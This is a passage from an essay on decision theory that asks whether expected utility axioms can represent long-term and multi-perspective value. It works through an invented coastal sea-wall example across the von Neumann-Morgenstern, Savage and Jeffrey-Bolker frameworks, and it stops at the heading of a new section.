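# Whether expected utility theory can represent long-term value and several perspectives at once

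## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to rank options whose outcomes are uncertain. It assigns a number, the utility, to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The option with the highest total ranks first. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this kind in 1738 for gambles over money. The modern version dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from a person's preferences. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended their result to cases where the probabilities are not given. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, with this extension the theory became the dominant economic model of individual decision-making. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published another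 version in 1965.

Textbooks usually illustrate expected utility theory with small examples, such as an umbrella, a holiday or a cash prize. It is less obvious whether the theory can also represent value that is abstract, lies centuries in the future or looks different from different standpoints.

### A town and its sea wall

Suppose a coastal town must decide whether to build a sea wall whose effects will last two centuries. The wall would protect the streets behind it but destroy the beach and salt marsh in front of it, and most of the people it will affect are not yet born. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the sea rises either a little or a lot over that time, and the council puts the probability of a large rise at 40%. The utilities below are invented.

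| | Small rise (60%) | Large rise (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | 70 | 60 | 66 |
| Do not build | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The layout follows Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, which uses it for the choice between a year on a boat and a year at home. The expected utility of building is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66, and the expected utility of not building is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so the town should build. With these utilities, it should not build if the probability of a large rise is below one third.

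The 70 and the 60 need a justification. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's begins with a preference relation, which ranks options using judgements of the form "A is at least as good as B". A person is indifferent between two options if they judge each to be at least as good as the other. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the numbers match the ranking.

Ranking the four outcomes in the table does not determine their utilities. The council could replace 70 and 60 with 20 and 10 without changing the order, but building would then score 16, less than not building. The utilities must therefore show how far apart the outcomes are in value as well as their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries to measure this, a method Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The best outcome, no wall and a small rise, is given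 a utility of 100, and the worst, no wall and a large rise, a utility of 0. The council is then asked what chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst would be exactly as good as a wall and a small rise for certain. If the answer is 70%, the utility of a wall and a small rise is 70.

The choice of 0 and 100 is a convention, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Doubling every utility in the table and adding ten still leaves building ahead of not building, by 142 to 130. An outcome with a utility of 60 is not "twice as good" as one with a utility of 30, because a different scale would give a different ratio.

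### The four axioms

This procedure works only if the council's preferences over lotteries hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down four conditions, or axioms.

- *Completeness*: of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. The council can rank a dry town with no marsh against a flooded town with a marsh, or else it finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A council that ranks the wall above raised dunes, and the dunes above doing nothing, ranks the wall above doing nothing.
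- *Continuity*: no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be outweighed. However dreadful the loss of the town, there is some chance of it that the council would run to save the cost of the wall.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. If the council prefers the wall to the dunes, it prefers a coin toss between the wall and a government buy-out to a coin toss between the dunes and that buy-out.

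A representation theorem states that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that preferences satisfy the theorem's four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

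The table shows roughly why the theorem is true. Building gives the town a 60% chance of an outcome as good as a 70% chance of the best one, and a 40% chance of an outcome as good as a 60% chance of the best one. By independence, the council can swap each outcome for its equivalent lottery without making the whole better or worse. After the swap, only the best and worst outcomes are left, and the chance of the best is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 66%. This last step assumes that only the final chances matter, not how many draws produce them. Not building gives a 60% chance of the best outcome. The council is therefore choosing between a 66% and a 60% chance of the same outcome, and these chances are the expected utilities of the two options.

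People do break these axioms. In the best-known case, which the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. When tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing either way, many of the same people would rather have $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 than $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. But within each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, and the two choices are identical on the other 34 tickets. Independence therefore rules out holding both preferences at once. It allows either preference alone, and it doesn't forbid wanting money or being cautious.

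### The argument

A claim about long-term value starts from that feature of the axioms and can be stated as three premises and a conclusion.

1. The axioms constrain the pattern of preferences, not what the preferences are about.
2. Nothing in the axioms limits how far ahead an outcome lies.
3. Nothing in the axioms limits whose standpoint the ranking expresses.

Therefore the axioms do not by themselves prevent anyone from modelling long-term, many-sided value as expected utility.

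The premise about content has wide support. Thoma writes that expected utility theory does not prescribe the specific content of an agent's ends and "merely rules out certain combinations of preferences". She adds that anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves will find the theory incomplete because of this neutrality. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a teaching page for economics students, likewise says that the outcomes of a lottery "could be anything", including events.

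The axioms are enough to support the premise about time, because they apply to any options A, B and C and contain no dates. Economists have used this generality since at least 1928, when Ramsey ranked whole streams of consumption over time.

The ranking may reflect the standpoint of one resident, of the council, or of nobody in particular if it expresses a moral judgement about which future is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that a utility function must be insensitive to ethical concerns. It also describes a method that ranks the options separately on each dimension of value and then combines the rankings. Under certain assumptions, the combined ranking fits expected utility theory. A combined ranking is necessary because the axioms apply to one preference relation at a time, though any number of considerations can go into that relation.

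All three premises look true of the four axioms as written. The weak point is the step to the conclusion, because an axiom that mentions no subject matter can still be far more reasonable for some subjects than for others. Completeness is easy to accept when every option is an investment portfolio, but harder, as the encyclopedia notes, when the choice is between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Sensible people's preferences might therefore stop satisfying the axioms when they judge futures two hundred years off by several values at once. The words "by themselves" in the conclusion leave that possibility open. Some work in AI alignment supports this doubt. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that utility functions assume away values people cannot trade off. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart,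 Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) objects to how heavily the field relies on utility maximisation as a model of what humans value.

### Axioms of reason and assumptions of structure

The proofs use both rationality axioms and structural assumptions. A rationality axiom is a condition that a reasonable person's preferences arguably ought to meet. A structural assumption is a condition on which options, and how many, she must rank for the proof to work.

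Transitivity has a good claim to be a rationality axiom. Suppose a woman finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, which leaves her with what she started with and less money. No similar argument shows that a person is irrational for having no view about some outlandish lottery. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a view even there, since it applies to a set of lotteries that contains every mixture of its members. The council would have to rank a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of losing the town and a near-certainty of a restored marsh against every other lottery in the set.

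Savage's theory requires much more. In it, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and the person must rank all such functions. These include constant acts, which bring about the same outcome whatever happens. Thoma's example is an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Two further conditions, which Savage labelled P5 and P6, require that the person is not indifferent between all acts and that she can divide the states of the world into events as improbable as she likes. Neither condition places much demand on her reason. P6 is easy to meet because she can always split an event in two by imagining a coin toss. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require the invented acts, but it does require every proposition to be endlessly divisible, which imagined coin tosses also make possible.

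Completeness is hard to place in either group. It is an axiom of the theorems like the others, but many philosophers hold that the requirements of rationality apply only to the judgements a person actually makes, and that she need not make one about everything. Most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, require only that a person *could* fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking any of the other rules.

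The distinction matters because the premise about content is safe for the rationality axioms but much less so for Savage's structure. For his axioms to be plausible, the description of an outcome has to include everything that affects its value. For the town, that may well include how far the sea rose, since dry streets mean something different after a large rise than after a small one. But if "dry streets after a large rise" is an outcome, Savage's full set of acts includes one that produces it in a state where the sea has risen only a little. The more detailed the outcomes, the more of these contradictory acts the council has to rank. This limits what preferences can comfortably be about, and the limit applies to rich descriptions of a distant future.

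A council that fails a structural assumption loses the theorem's guarantee that its preferences have an expected utility representation. This doesn't make it irrational, and the council may still have a valid utility function, because Savage's conditions are sufficient for such a representation but not all of them are necessary. The sea-wall table, for example, has only two states and so cannot satisfy P6, yet we can still read expected utilities from it.

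### What it means to represent a value

A utility function can "represent" the town's values in three senses. It can *fit* the council's preferences, in that its expected value ranks the options as the council does. It can *describe* what the council values and how strongly. Or it can be a function that someone can write down and *use* to decide. The representation theorems establish that some utility function fits, but people often assume the other two senses as well.

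In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that a model can fit an agent's behaviour without describing the agent. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They then imagine that Sherlock Holmes's preferences satisfy every axiom and that he really does maximise expected utility. If his beliefs and desires were replaced with those of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences stayed the same, the theorem would yield the same probabilities and utilities as before, but these would no longer describe anything in Holmes's head.

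Numbers other than probabilities can also match a person's preferences about what to bet on. Meacham and Weisberg take each probability p below 1 and turn it into 1/(1 − p) − 2, so the council's 60% and 40% become 0.5 and roughly −0.33. These are not probabilities, since one is negative and they do not sum to one. But the small rise still has a higher number than the large one, and that order is all we can learn from which event the council chooses to stake a prize on.

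Meacham and Weisberg use the name Representation Accuracy for the premise that if a person's preferences fit a unique pair of probability and utility functions, those functions describe her actual degrees of belief and her actual utilities. Without this premise, a person can meet the demand to be representable while acting against his own desires. In their example, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of single malt in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. He still meets the demand as long as his behaviour matches that of some possible maximiser, perhaps a puritanical one. They think adding the premise does not help much. As a claim about psychology it lacks evidence, because real people violate the axioms so regularly that nobody has observed the minds of people who don't. As a definition of "utility" it is true but empty, because anyone who has utilities in that sense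 already maximises them and needs no advice to do so.

Some decision theorists would accept the definition and see no problem with it. Thoma calls them constructivists. They regard utility as only a convenient summary of preferences, and Savage presented his theory in that spirit. For them, the instruction to maximise expected utility just means having preferences that obey the axioms. Realists, who take utility to measure something like strength of desire, have to argue for maximising on other grounds. Thoma reports Richard Pettigrew's argument that if utility captures everything an agent cares about, she should go by her best estimate of it. By a mathematical result, any other weighted sum is further from the truth than the expectation, however things turn out. This is a decent argument for maximising, but it starts from utilities that already measure what the agent cares about, so it cannot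 show that the numbers extracted from her preferences are those utilities.

A town council that backs whatever its largest building contractor favours could have rankings that are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. A utility function would fit those rankings even if they reflected nothing the residents care about, whether the marsh or their great-grandchildren. The three premises support the claim that a utility function can fit a set of preferences. Anyone who claims that the function also describes long-term value or several perspectives needs a reason to think that the preferences reflect them.

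Whether people can use expected utility theory to make decisions is a separate question. The sea-wall calculation needed only two states and four utilities, but one covering two centuries of coastal history would need many more. Thoma distinguishes between expected utility as a standard for judging decisions and as a procedure for making them, and it might be a good standard but a bad procedure. If councillors are poor at estimating expected utilities, they may do better with a cruder rule, such as building a metre above the highest flood on record.

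## What an outcome can be in each of the three theories

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave the content of preferences almost entirely open. This is less clearly true of Savage's theory, which separates outcomes from the states of the world that produce them and requires a person to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Jeffrey's theory has no final outcomes. A person ranks propositions, and the value of each one depends partly on what the person believes.

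### Any outcome, but every lottery

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem begins with a set of outcomes, and anything can belong to the set. A flooded street can, and so can the death of a dialect, or the town's still having a lifeboat in 2226. The proof uses no fact about an outcome except where the lotteries containing it fall in the ranking. In symbols, for outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and the utility function u that the theorem provides, a lottery with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is at least as good as one with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ exactly when

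p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ).

Every other function that works equals au + b, where a is positive.

The method of finding utilities from equally good chances also works for outcomes outside the original range from best to worst. Suppose the council wants to add a flood that comes at night and kills people, which is worse than the flooded town it gave a utility of 0. It asks what chance of the best outcome, which has a utility of 100, would be exactly as good as a flooded town without deaths if the deadly flood happened otherwise. If the answer is 80%, then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × u = 0, and the deadly flood has a utility of −400. The council could assign a utility to the loss of a marsh orchid in the same way. It may find the question hard to answer, but the theory doesn't exclude any outcome for being abstract or far off.

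Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory restricts uncertainty more than it restricts outcomes. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) describes its domain as one in which all probabilities are available. This is true of a roulette wheel, but for two centuries of sea level, someone has to supply the 40% before the theory can be applied.

The council must also rank gambles that nobody could run. A lottery can attach any probabilities to any outcomes, so one lottery is a coin toss between "no wall and a small rise" and "a wall and a large rise", even though a coin can't determine the sea level. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes this point with a coin that decides tomorrow's weather. Setting up such a gamble would mean altering the causal relations in the world, but the person ranking it still has to imagine being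 offered it. This hardly matters for cash prizes, since a casino could organise the gamble, but almost every lottery over coastal histories is impossible to set up.

### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Savage removed the need to start with known probabilities by describing a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. States are the ways the world might be in respects the person cannot control, and consequences are Savage's version of outcomes. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, quotes Savage's definition of a consequence as "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned", which is as broad as what von Neumann and Morgenstern allow.

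Savage's theory restricts how consequences, states and acts fit together. According to Bradley, a state and an act must jointly fix the consequence, the probability of a state must not depend on the act, and the desirability of a consequence must not depend on the state or act that brings it about. The height of the sea can be a state because a wall doesn't change it, but the number of people living on the low ground can't, because a wall makes people more likely to settle there. Bradley gives the example of health insurance, which may lead people to take less care of their health. To use Savage's theory, the council would have to replace the number of residents with facts the wall doesn't influence, such as how readily people in this region build behind walls.

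Savage's first postulate is that the ranking of acts is complete and transitive. His second is the sure-thing principle, which the following four plans illustrate.

| | Small rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | New promenade | Government buy-out |
| Plan 2 | Restored marsh | Government buy-out |
| Plan 3 | New promenade | Ruined town |
| Plan 4 | Restored marsh | Ruined town |

If the council prefers plan 1 to plan 2, it must prefer plan 3 to plan 4, because in both comparisons the plans differ only after a small rise, and in the same way. The principle plays the same role for events as independence does for lotteries, and the preferences in Allais's ticket gamble violate both.

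A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg is more awkward for a theory meant to handle unknown probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each choice, yellow pays the same under both bets, so the sure-thing principle forbids this combination of preferences. No probabilities fit it either, because the first preference requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires it to be less probable. Bradley reports that most of Savage's supporters call these people irrational, though he disagrees. The dispute matters for the sea wall because the probability of a given sea level in two hundred years is much more like the unknown chance of drawing black than the known chance of drawing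 red.

Two more postulates separate values from beliefs. The third, state independence, requires that if the council prefers a promenade to a marsh outright, it also prefers the promenade given any event it does not rule out. The fourth requires that the prize does not affect which event the council chooses to stake it on.

Savage derives the probabilities from choices between bets with these stakes. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences. Suppose the council would rather win a prize if the sea rises a lot than if one of 409 chosen sequences comes up, but prefers to bet on the coin when 410 sequences win. Its probability for a large rise must lie between 0.3994 and 0.4004, and more tosses would narrow that range. Savage's sixth postulate, P6, guarantees events fine enough for this. With these probabilities, each act becomes a lottery over its consequences, so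 Savage could derive utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

By the theorem, if a person satisfies the first six postulates, her ranking of acts with finitely many consequences matches their ranking by expected utility. The probability function over events is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit. A seventh postulate extends this result to acts with infinitely many consequences, but the utility function must then be bounded.

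Abdellaoui and Wakker replace Savage's P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events that are all possible and equally likely. The second says that if making an improvement throughout an event would lift one act from below another to above it, then making it on some part of that event would leave the two acts ranked equally. Their version covers some cases with only finitely many states, and one in which every probability is a rational number, so Savage's proof uses a continuum of events mostly for convenience. They keep his assumption about acts, though, and treat each consequence as an act that yields it in every state.

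Bradley points out that there is "exactly one" probability function only if we measure utility on the same scale in every state, which the postulates do not require. Otherwise, different probabilities can represent the same preferences. In the sea-wall table, for example, we could give each rise a probability of 50%, multiply the utilities after a small rise by 1.2, and multiply those after a large rise by 0.8.

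| | Small rise (50%) | Large rise (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | 84 | 48 | 66 |
| Do not build | 120 | 0 | 60 |

The expected utilities are the same as before, and would be for any other act. A council that thinks a large rise less likely than a small one therefore has the same preferences as a council that thinks them equally likely but cares less about what happens after a large one. This loses information that matters for decisions about the distant future, because believing that something probably won't happen to one's great-grandchildren is very different from believing that it matters less if it does.

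### The town that thrives whatever the sea does

Savage measured how much the council values a consequence by how the council ranks the act that produces that consequence in every state. This assumes that every consequence has such an act, a premise Gaifman and Liu call the constant acts assumption in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. Savage never stated it, but his proof needs it, and it follows from his requirement that the person rank every function from states to consequences.

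The constant act for the consequence "the town thrives for two centuries" is "the town thrives for two centuries, whatever happens to the sea". Savage's states are meant to be complete, "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", so in some of them the sea rises so far that the ground under the town stays under water whatever anyone builds. The constant act yields a thriving town even in those states. No council could perform it, because those states rule the consequence out.

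Gaifman and Liu find the same trouble in Savage's own omelette example. A man has to finish an omelette that his wife began. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, is lying on the table. The constant acts assumption requires an act that makes a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. The man can probably imagine such a miracle, but he also has to rank it on a par with the things that might really happen, which is a lot to expect even of an ideally rational person.

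The original sea-wall table has four consequences and two states, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible acts. Twelve of them assign at least one state a consequence that contradicts it, such as "no wall and a small rise" when the rise is large. Two more involve building only if the rise will be small or only if it will be large, which would require the council to know the rise in advance. Only the remaining two, building and not building, are on the agenda. With ten consequences and ten states, there would be ten billion acts.

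The council could avoid the contradictions by leaving the sea out of the consequences, since "a wall" and "no wall" can both occur after any rise. But having no wall is worth 100 after a small rise and 0 after a large one, and Savage did not allow the value of a consequence to vary with the state. Bradley thinks it very hard to satisfy all of Savage's conditions together, because some are easier to meet with coarse descriptions and others with fine ones.

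The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a letter to Savage, published as Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Savage replied that such acts serve "something like construction lines in geometry". A person can say whether an act would be attractive without having it available. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody can perform the acts, because people do compare impossible things. A councillor, for example, may know that she would love the town to thrive at any sea level.

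Bradley thinks the reply underestimates the problem, and gives the example of life insurance. The outcome "the policy pays out and I am dead" cannot happen in a state in which he is alive. If he prefers being paid and alive to being paid and dead, state independence requires him to have the same preference conditional on being dead, and he sees no reason why he should. Similarly, it isn't clear what it would mean for the council to prefer a thriving high street to a quiet one given that the street is permanently under the sea.

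Another defence is that the council need not rank the absurd acts as long as it could add them to its ranking consistently. This is easy in the sea-wall case. "No wall and a small rise, whatever the sea does" has an expected utility of 100, and simple arithmetic gives the expected utilities of the other fifteen acts. But that arithmetic starts from the utilities, which Savage wanted to derive from the ranking. The defence therefore shows that the council is consistent without giving it a way to measure what its outcomes are worth.

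Savage also suggested to Aumann that a consequence is ultimately an experience, a state of the person rather than of the world. Experiences might keep the same value in different states of the world, whereas dry streets do not. Bradley doubts this, because he generally prefers amusement to sadness, but not when a close friend has just died. The suggestion also makes long-term value harder to represent. The survival of a rare plant on a marsh that nobody visits is not an experience, and neither is the town's charter still being in force in two hundred years, so these could count only through somebody's awareness of them. The suggestion would save constant acts, but the theory would lose much of the generality that made it attractive.

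### How far Gaifman and Liu weaken the requirement

Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's theory needs only two constant acts, provided the person is not indifferent between them. Their main construction, which they first published in *Context-Dependent Utilities* (2015), measures a consequence only where it can occur.

Suppose the two constant acts are that a hospital twenty miles inland gets a new wing, with a utility of 1, and that nothing special happens, with a utility of 0. Both are possible whatever the sea does. Bets with these two prizes give the council's probabilities, including the 40% for a large rise. Now take a consequence that requires a large rise, say that a salt marsh spreads over the golf course. The council compares two acts:

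- the marsh spreads over the golf course if the rise is large, and otherwise nothing special happens;
- the hospital gets its wing if the rise is large and two fair coins both land heads, and otherwise nothing special happens.

The second act has a 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 chance of producing the wing. If the council is indifferent between the two acts, then 0.4 × u = 0.1, so the marsh has a utility of 0.25. Nobody has to imagine the sea reaching the golf course after a small rise. In general, for a consequence no better than the wing, one finds a part of the event on which it occurs such that getting the wing on that part is exactly as good as getting the consequence on the whole event. The utility of the consequence is the probability of that part divided by the probability of the whole event.

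The result covers only acts with finitely many consequences, and only consequences that some act produces with a probability above zero. Savage had considered allowing only finite acts. He observed that one could round the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond and get finitely many possible lengths, but he thought the same reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu answer that a decision theory only has to handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences. That seems right for a decision about two centuries of tides, but it is less obvious for a decision about a future with no end.

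Their acts also remain closed under what they call cut-and-paste, meaning that for any two acts and any event, there is a third act that follows one if the event occurs and the other if it does not. Combining building and not building in this way produces four of the sixteen acts. This excludes the twelve contradictory acts but keeps the two that require foresight, along with gambles that make a hospital wing depend on the sea and a pair of coins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Bradley has obtained a result similar to Savage's without the full set of acts, by adding structure to the objects of preference.

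This mostly answers the objection from impossible acts, at least where finitely many consequences are enough. The council can include the sea level, the date and the condition of the marsh in every consequence, and its preferences can still determine a utility function. It must consider strange gambles, but they are not much stranger than those in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

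Broome raises a deeper objection to separating consequences from everything else. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that a swimmer may get cramp and drown, so how good the swim is depends on how probable these things are. Savage could treat the swim as final within a small world, a simplified description that leaves out most detail. Broome grants that such a distinction often works in practice. But it is hard to defend in principle, and it gets harder the more time an outcome has to unfold, because an outcome like "the town thrives for two centuries" covers many different possible events.

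Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, does not make this distinction. All preferences are between propositions, and a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "The council builds the wall", "the sea rises a lot" and "the town thrives" are all propositions. Whether something is a state or a consequence depends on who is deciding. Bradley notes that flooding in low-lying areas is a state of the world to someone buying a house and a consequence to someone making environmental policy.

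If two propositions are in the ranking, so are their negations and the proposition that at least one of them is true. The only exception is the impossible proposition, which is not ranked. The council therefore never has to consider a town that thrives under conditions that rule out its thriving. It also doesn't have to assign any new probabilities, because when it joins two propositions with "or", each keeps the probability the council already gives it.

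Apart from completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, the axioms are averaging and impartiality. Both are about propositions that cannot be true together.

Under averaging, "A or B" ranks between A and B, or level with both if they are level with each other. If it is better for the town to thrive with its marsh than to thrive behind a wall with no marsh, then thriving in one of these two ways is worse than the first and better than the second. Broome notes that this is much weaker than independence, which covers mixtures in any proportion.

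Impartiality concerns a test for whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose the council is indifferent between A, that the town thrives behind a concrete wall, and B, that it thrives behind a stone one, and that both have a utility of 50. Let C be a better proposition with a utility of 90 and a probability of 0.1. If A also has a probability of 0.1, "A or C" has a utility of 70. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" has a utility of only 60, because C makes up a smaller share of the total probability. The council's preference for "A or C" therefore shows that it considers A less probable than B. If it were indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", it would consider A and B equally probable. The axiom says that if the test shows A and B to be equally probable with one such C, it must give the same result with any other third proposition.

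Broome admits that this axiom is unsatisfactory, because the reason for accepting it assumes that the utility of "A or C" is a weighted average, which the theorem is supposed to prove. Savage's fourth postulate, which provides his test for equal probability, has the same defect.

Bolker also assumed that the set of propositions is atomless, meaning that its propositions can be divided endlessly into more specific ones. For example, "the town thrives" divides into thriving with a fishing fleet and thriving without one, and each of these divides again. So no proposition in the set describes just one possible world.

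Given these assumptions, Bolker proved that there are a probability function P and a utility function U such that one proposition is at least as good as another exactly when its utility is at least as high. Broome gives the formula that makes this an expected utility. If A can be true in two ways, A₁ and A₂, which exclude each other, then

U(A) = [P(A₁)/P(A)] × U(A₁) + [P(A₂)/P(A)] × U(A₂).

Each fraction is the probability of one way the proposition A could be true, given that A is true. The utility of A is therefore the average utility of these ways, weighted by their probabilities.

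Suppose a town council assigns a probability of 0.2 to the town thriving with its marsh, at a utility of 90, and 0.3 to it thriving behind a wall, without the marsh, at a utility of 50. "The town thrives" then has a probability of 0.5 and a utility of (0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 50)/0.5 = 66. An ecologist then persuades the council that the marsh is much tougher than it had thought. The two probabilities change to 0.4 and 0.1, and the utility of "the town thrives" rises to (0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × 50)/0.5 = 82. The probability that the town thrives is still 0.5, and the council still values thriving with the marsh at 90 and without it at 50, so the utility rose only because the council changed its beliefs about how the town would thrive.

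The 90 and the 50 also depend on belief. Thriving with a marsh can happen in better and worse ways, so 90 is itself an average, weighted by how likely each way is. Since the propositions are atomless, each can always be divided into more specific ones, so no proposition has a value that is independent of belief.

Outcomes in this theory can therefore be abstract or distant, since anything the council can state as a proposition will do. But such an outcome has no fixed worth. Two residents who put "the town thrives" at 66 and 82 may agree about what matters and disagree only about ecology. Broome, whose paper uses the theory to re-examine John Harsanyi's theorem on adding up individual utilities, concludes that one cannot collect people's preferences about outcomes without their beliefs.

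Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, compare Savage's framework with Jeffrey and Bolker's by two standards. Richness requires that a person can represent every proposition she can entertain, including propositions about herself. Austerity requires that she need not consider anything she takes to be impossible. They conclude that Savage's framework meets neither standard. It cannot assign a probability to the proposition that the council will build, because acts are not events, and it includes acts she may take to be impossible, such as controlling a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, "we will build" is a proposition like any other, and impossible combinations are left out.

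Isaac Levi objects to this extra richness because he thinks probabilities for one's own acts make no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions his objection and replies by James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who think people often need such probabilities in order to deliberate. The theory's austerity also causes a problem when several people use one set of propositions. Averaging fails for a proposition with zero probability, because adding it to another proposition does not change the other's value. Broome notes that everyone who shares the set must therefore assign zero probability to the same propositions, which is a substantial assumption about a divided town.

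### What the weaker demands cost

Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, while Bolker's yields a family of them. If a utility function U fits the preferences, so does (aU + b)/(cU + d), as long as ad − bc is positive and cU + d is positive for every proposition. When c is 0, this changes only the zero and the unit of the utility scale, but otherwise the probabilities change too. The following table extends the example of the thriving town so that all the possibilities together have a utility of 0. The second pair of columns comes from multiplying each probability by 1 + 0.01U and dividing each utility by the same number.

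| | Probability | Utility | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrives with its marsh | 0.20 | 90 | 0.38 | 47.4 |
| Thrives behind a wall | 0.30 | 50 | 0.45 | 33.3 |
| Declines | 0.50 | −66 | 0.17 | −194.1 |

Both versions rank every proposition in the same order, as long as every more specific way of declining has a utility above −100 on the original scale. The council that believes the town is as likely to decline as not would then have the same preferences as the one that puts the chance at about one in six but considers decline far worse.

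Broome reports Bolker and Jeffrey's explanation, which is that other theories start from more preferences. Savage could determine the probabilities because he had the council's ranking of all those impossible acts. Even he had to measure utility on one scale across states, and without that convention the sea-wall table also fits more than one set of probabilities. So the looseness is not peculiar to Jeffrey's theory, though it is more visible there. It disappears if utility has no upper or lower limit. More practically, it also disappears if the council states its probability for each proposition, which leaves only the zero and the unit of utility open.

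The better-known objection comes from causal decision theorists, who hold that we should judge an act by what it causes, not by what it is evidence for. Broome discusses a prisoners' dilemma between twins, and his payoffs also fit two neighbouring towns that are each deciding whether to build a wall. A wall protects the town that builds it but strips the sand from the other town's beach. Each town gets 5 if neither builds and 1 if both do. If only one builds, it gets 7 and the other gets 0. The two councils think so much alike that each is 90% sure the other will make the same choice.

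Broome's formula ranks not building higher, with a utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, against 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 for building. Yet a council that cares only about its own town does better by building whatever the neighbour does. It gets 7 rather than 5 if the neighbour does not build, and 1 rather than 0 if the neighbour does. The council's decision not to build is evidence that the neighbour will not build either, but does not cause the neighbour to make that choice. Broome calls this a serious weakness because people often face such situations. His examples include workers deciding whether to join a union and a government deciding whether to expand the money supply.

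Broome replies that the objection works against a theory of decision but not against a theory of valuation. A selfish council ought to build, but it would still be better for the town if the council did not. If the councillors learned from a reliable source that they were not going to build, they would have reason to be pleased, because the neighbour probably would not build either. The formula captures this sense of "better", and he says that causal decision theory cannot.

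The reply has a drawback, since people usually want to know what is better in order to decide what to do. Broome accepts that judgments about what is better must eventually connect to decisions, but not that they must do so immediately. A government may need to work out how good various futures would be for people long before it chooses a policy. The reply is probably enough for the claim about long-term value, because that claim concerns whether a utility function can represent which futures are better.

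Someone who also wants a theory of decision can keep the propositions and change the rule for choosing. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein stress that the framework for describing beliefs and values is separate from the rule for picking an act. Jeffrey weighted each result by its probability given the act, while causal theorists use probabilities that reflect only what the act would bring about. The two rules agree in the original sea wall example, because building the wall neither changes the sea level nor gives the council any evidence about it.

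## Whole histories as outcomes, and whether the theory then says anything

People who care about the distant future usually care about what happens along the way as well as how things end. People in the town may care whether its marsh was recovering or dying, whether the lifeboat crew ever disbanded, and whether the council kept its word. A utility function can reflect all of this if each outcome is a history, a complete course of events from start to end. But if an outcome can include everything that happens, it is hard to find a preference that the theory rules out.

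### A utility for each history

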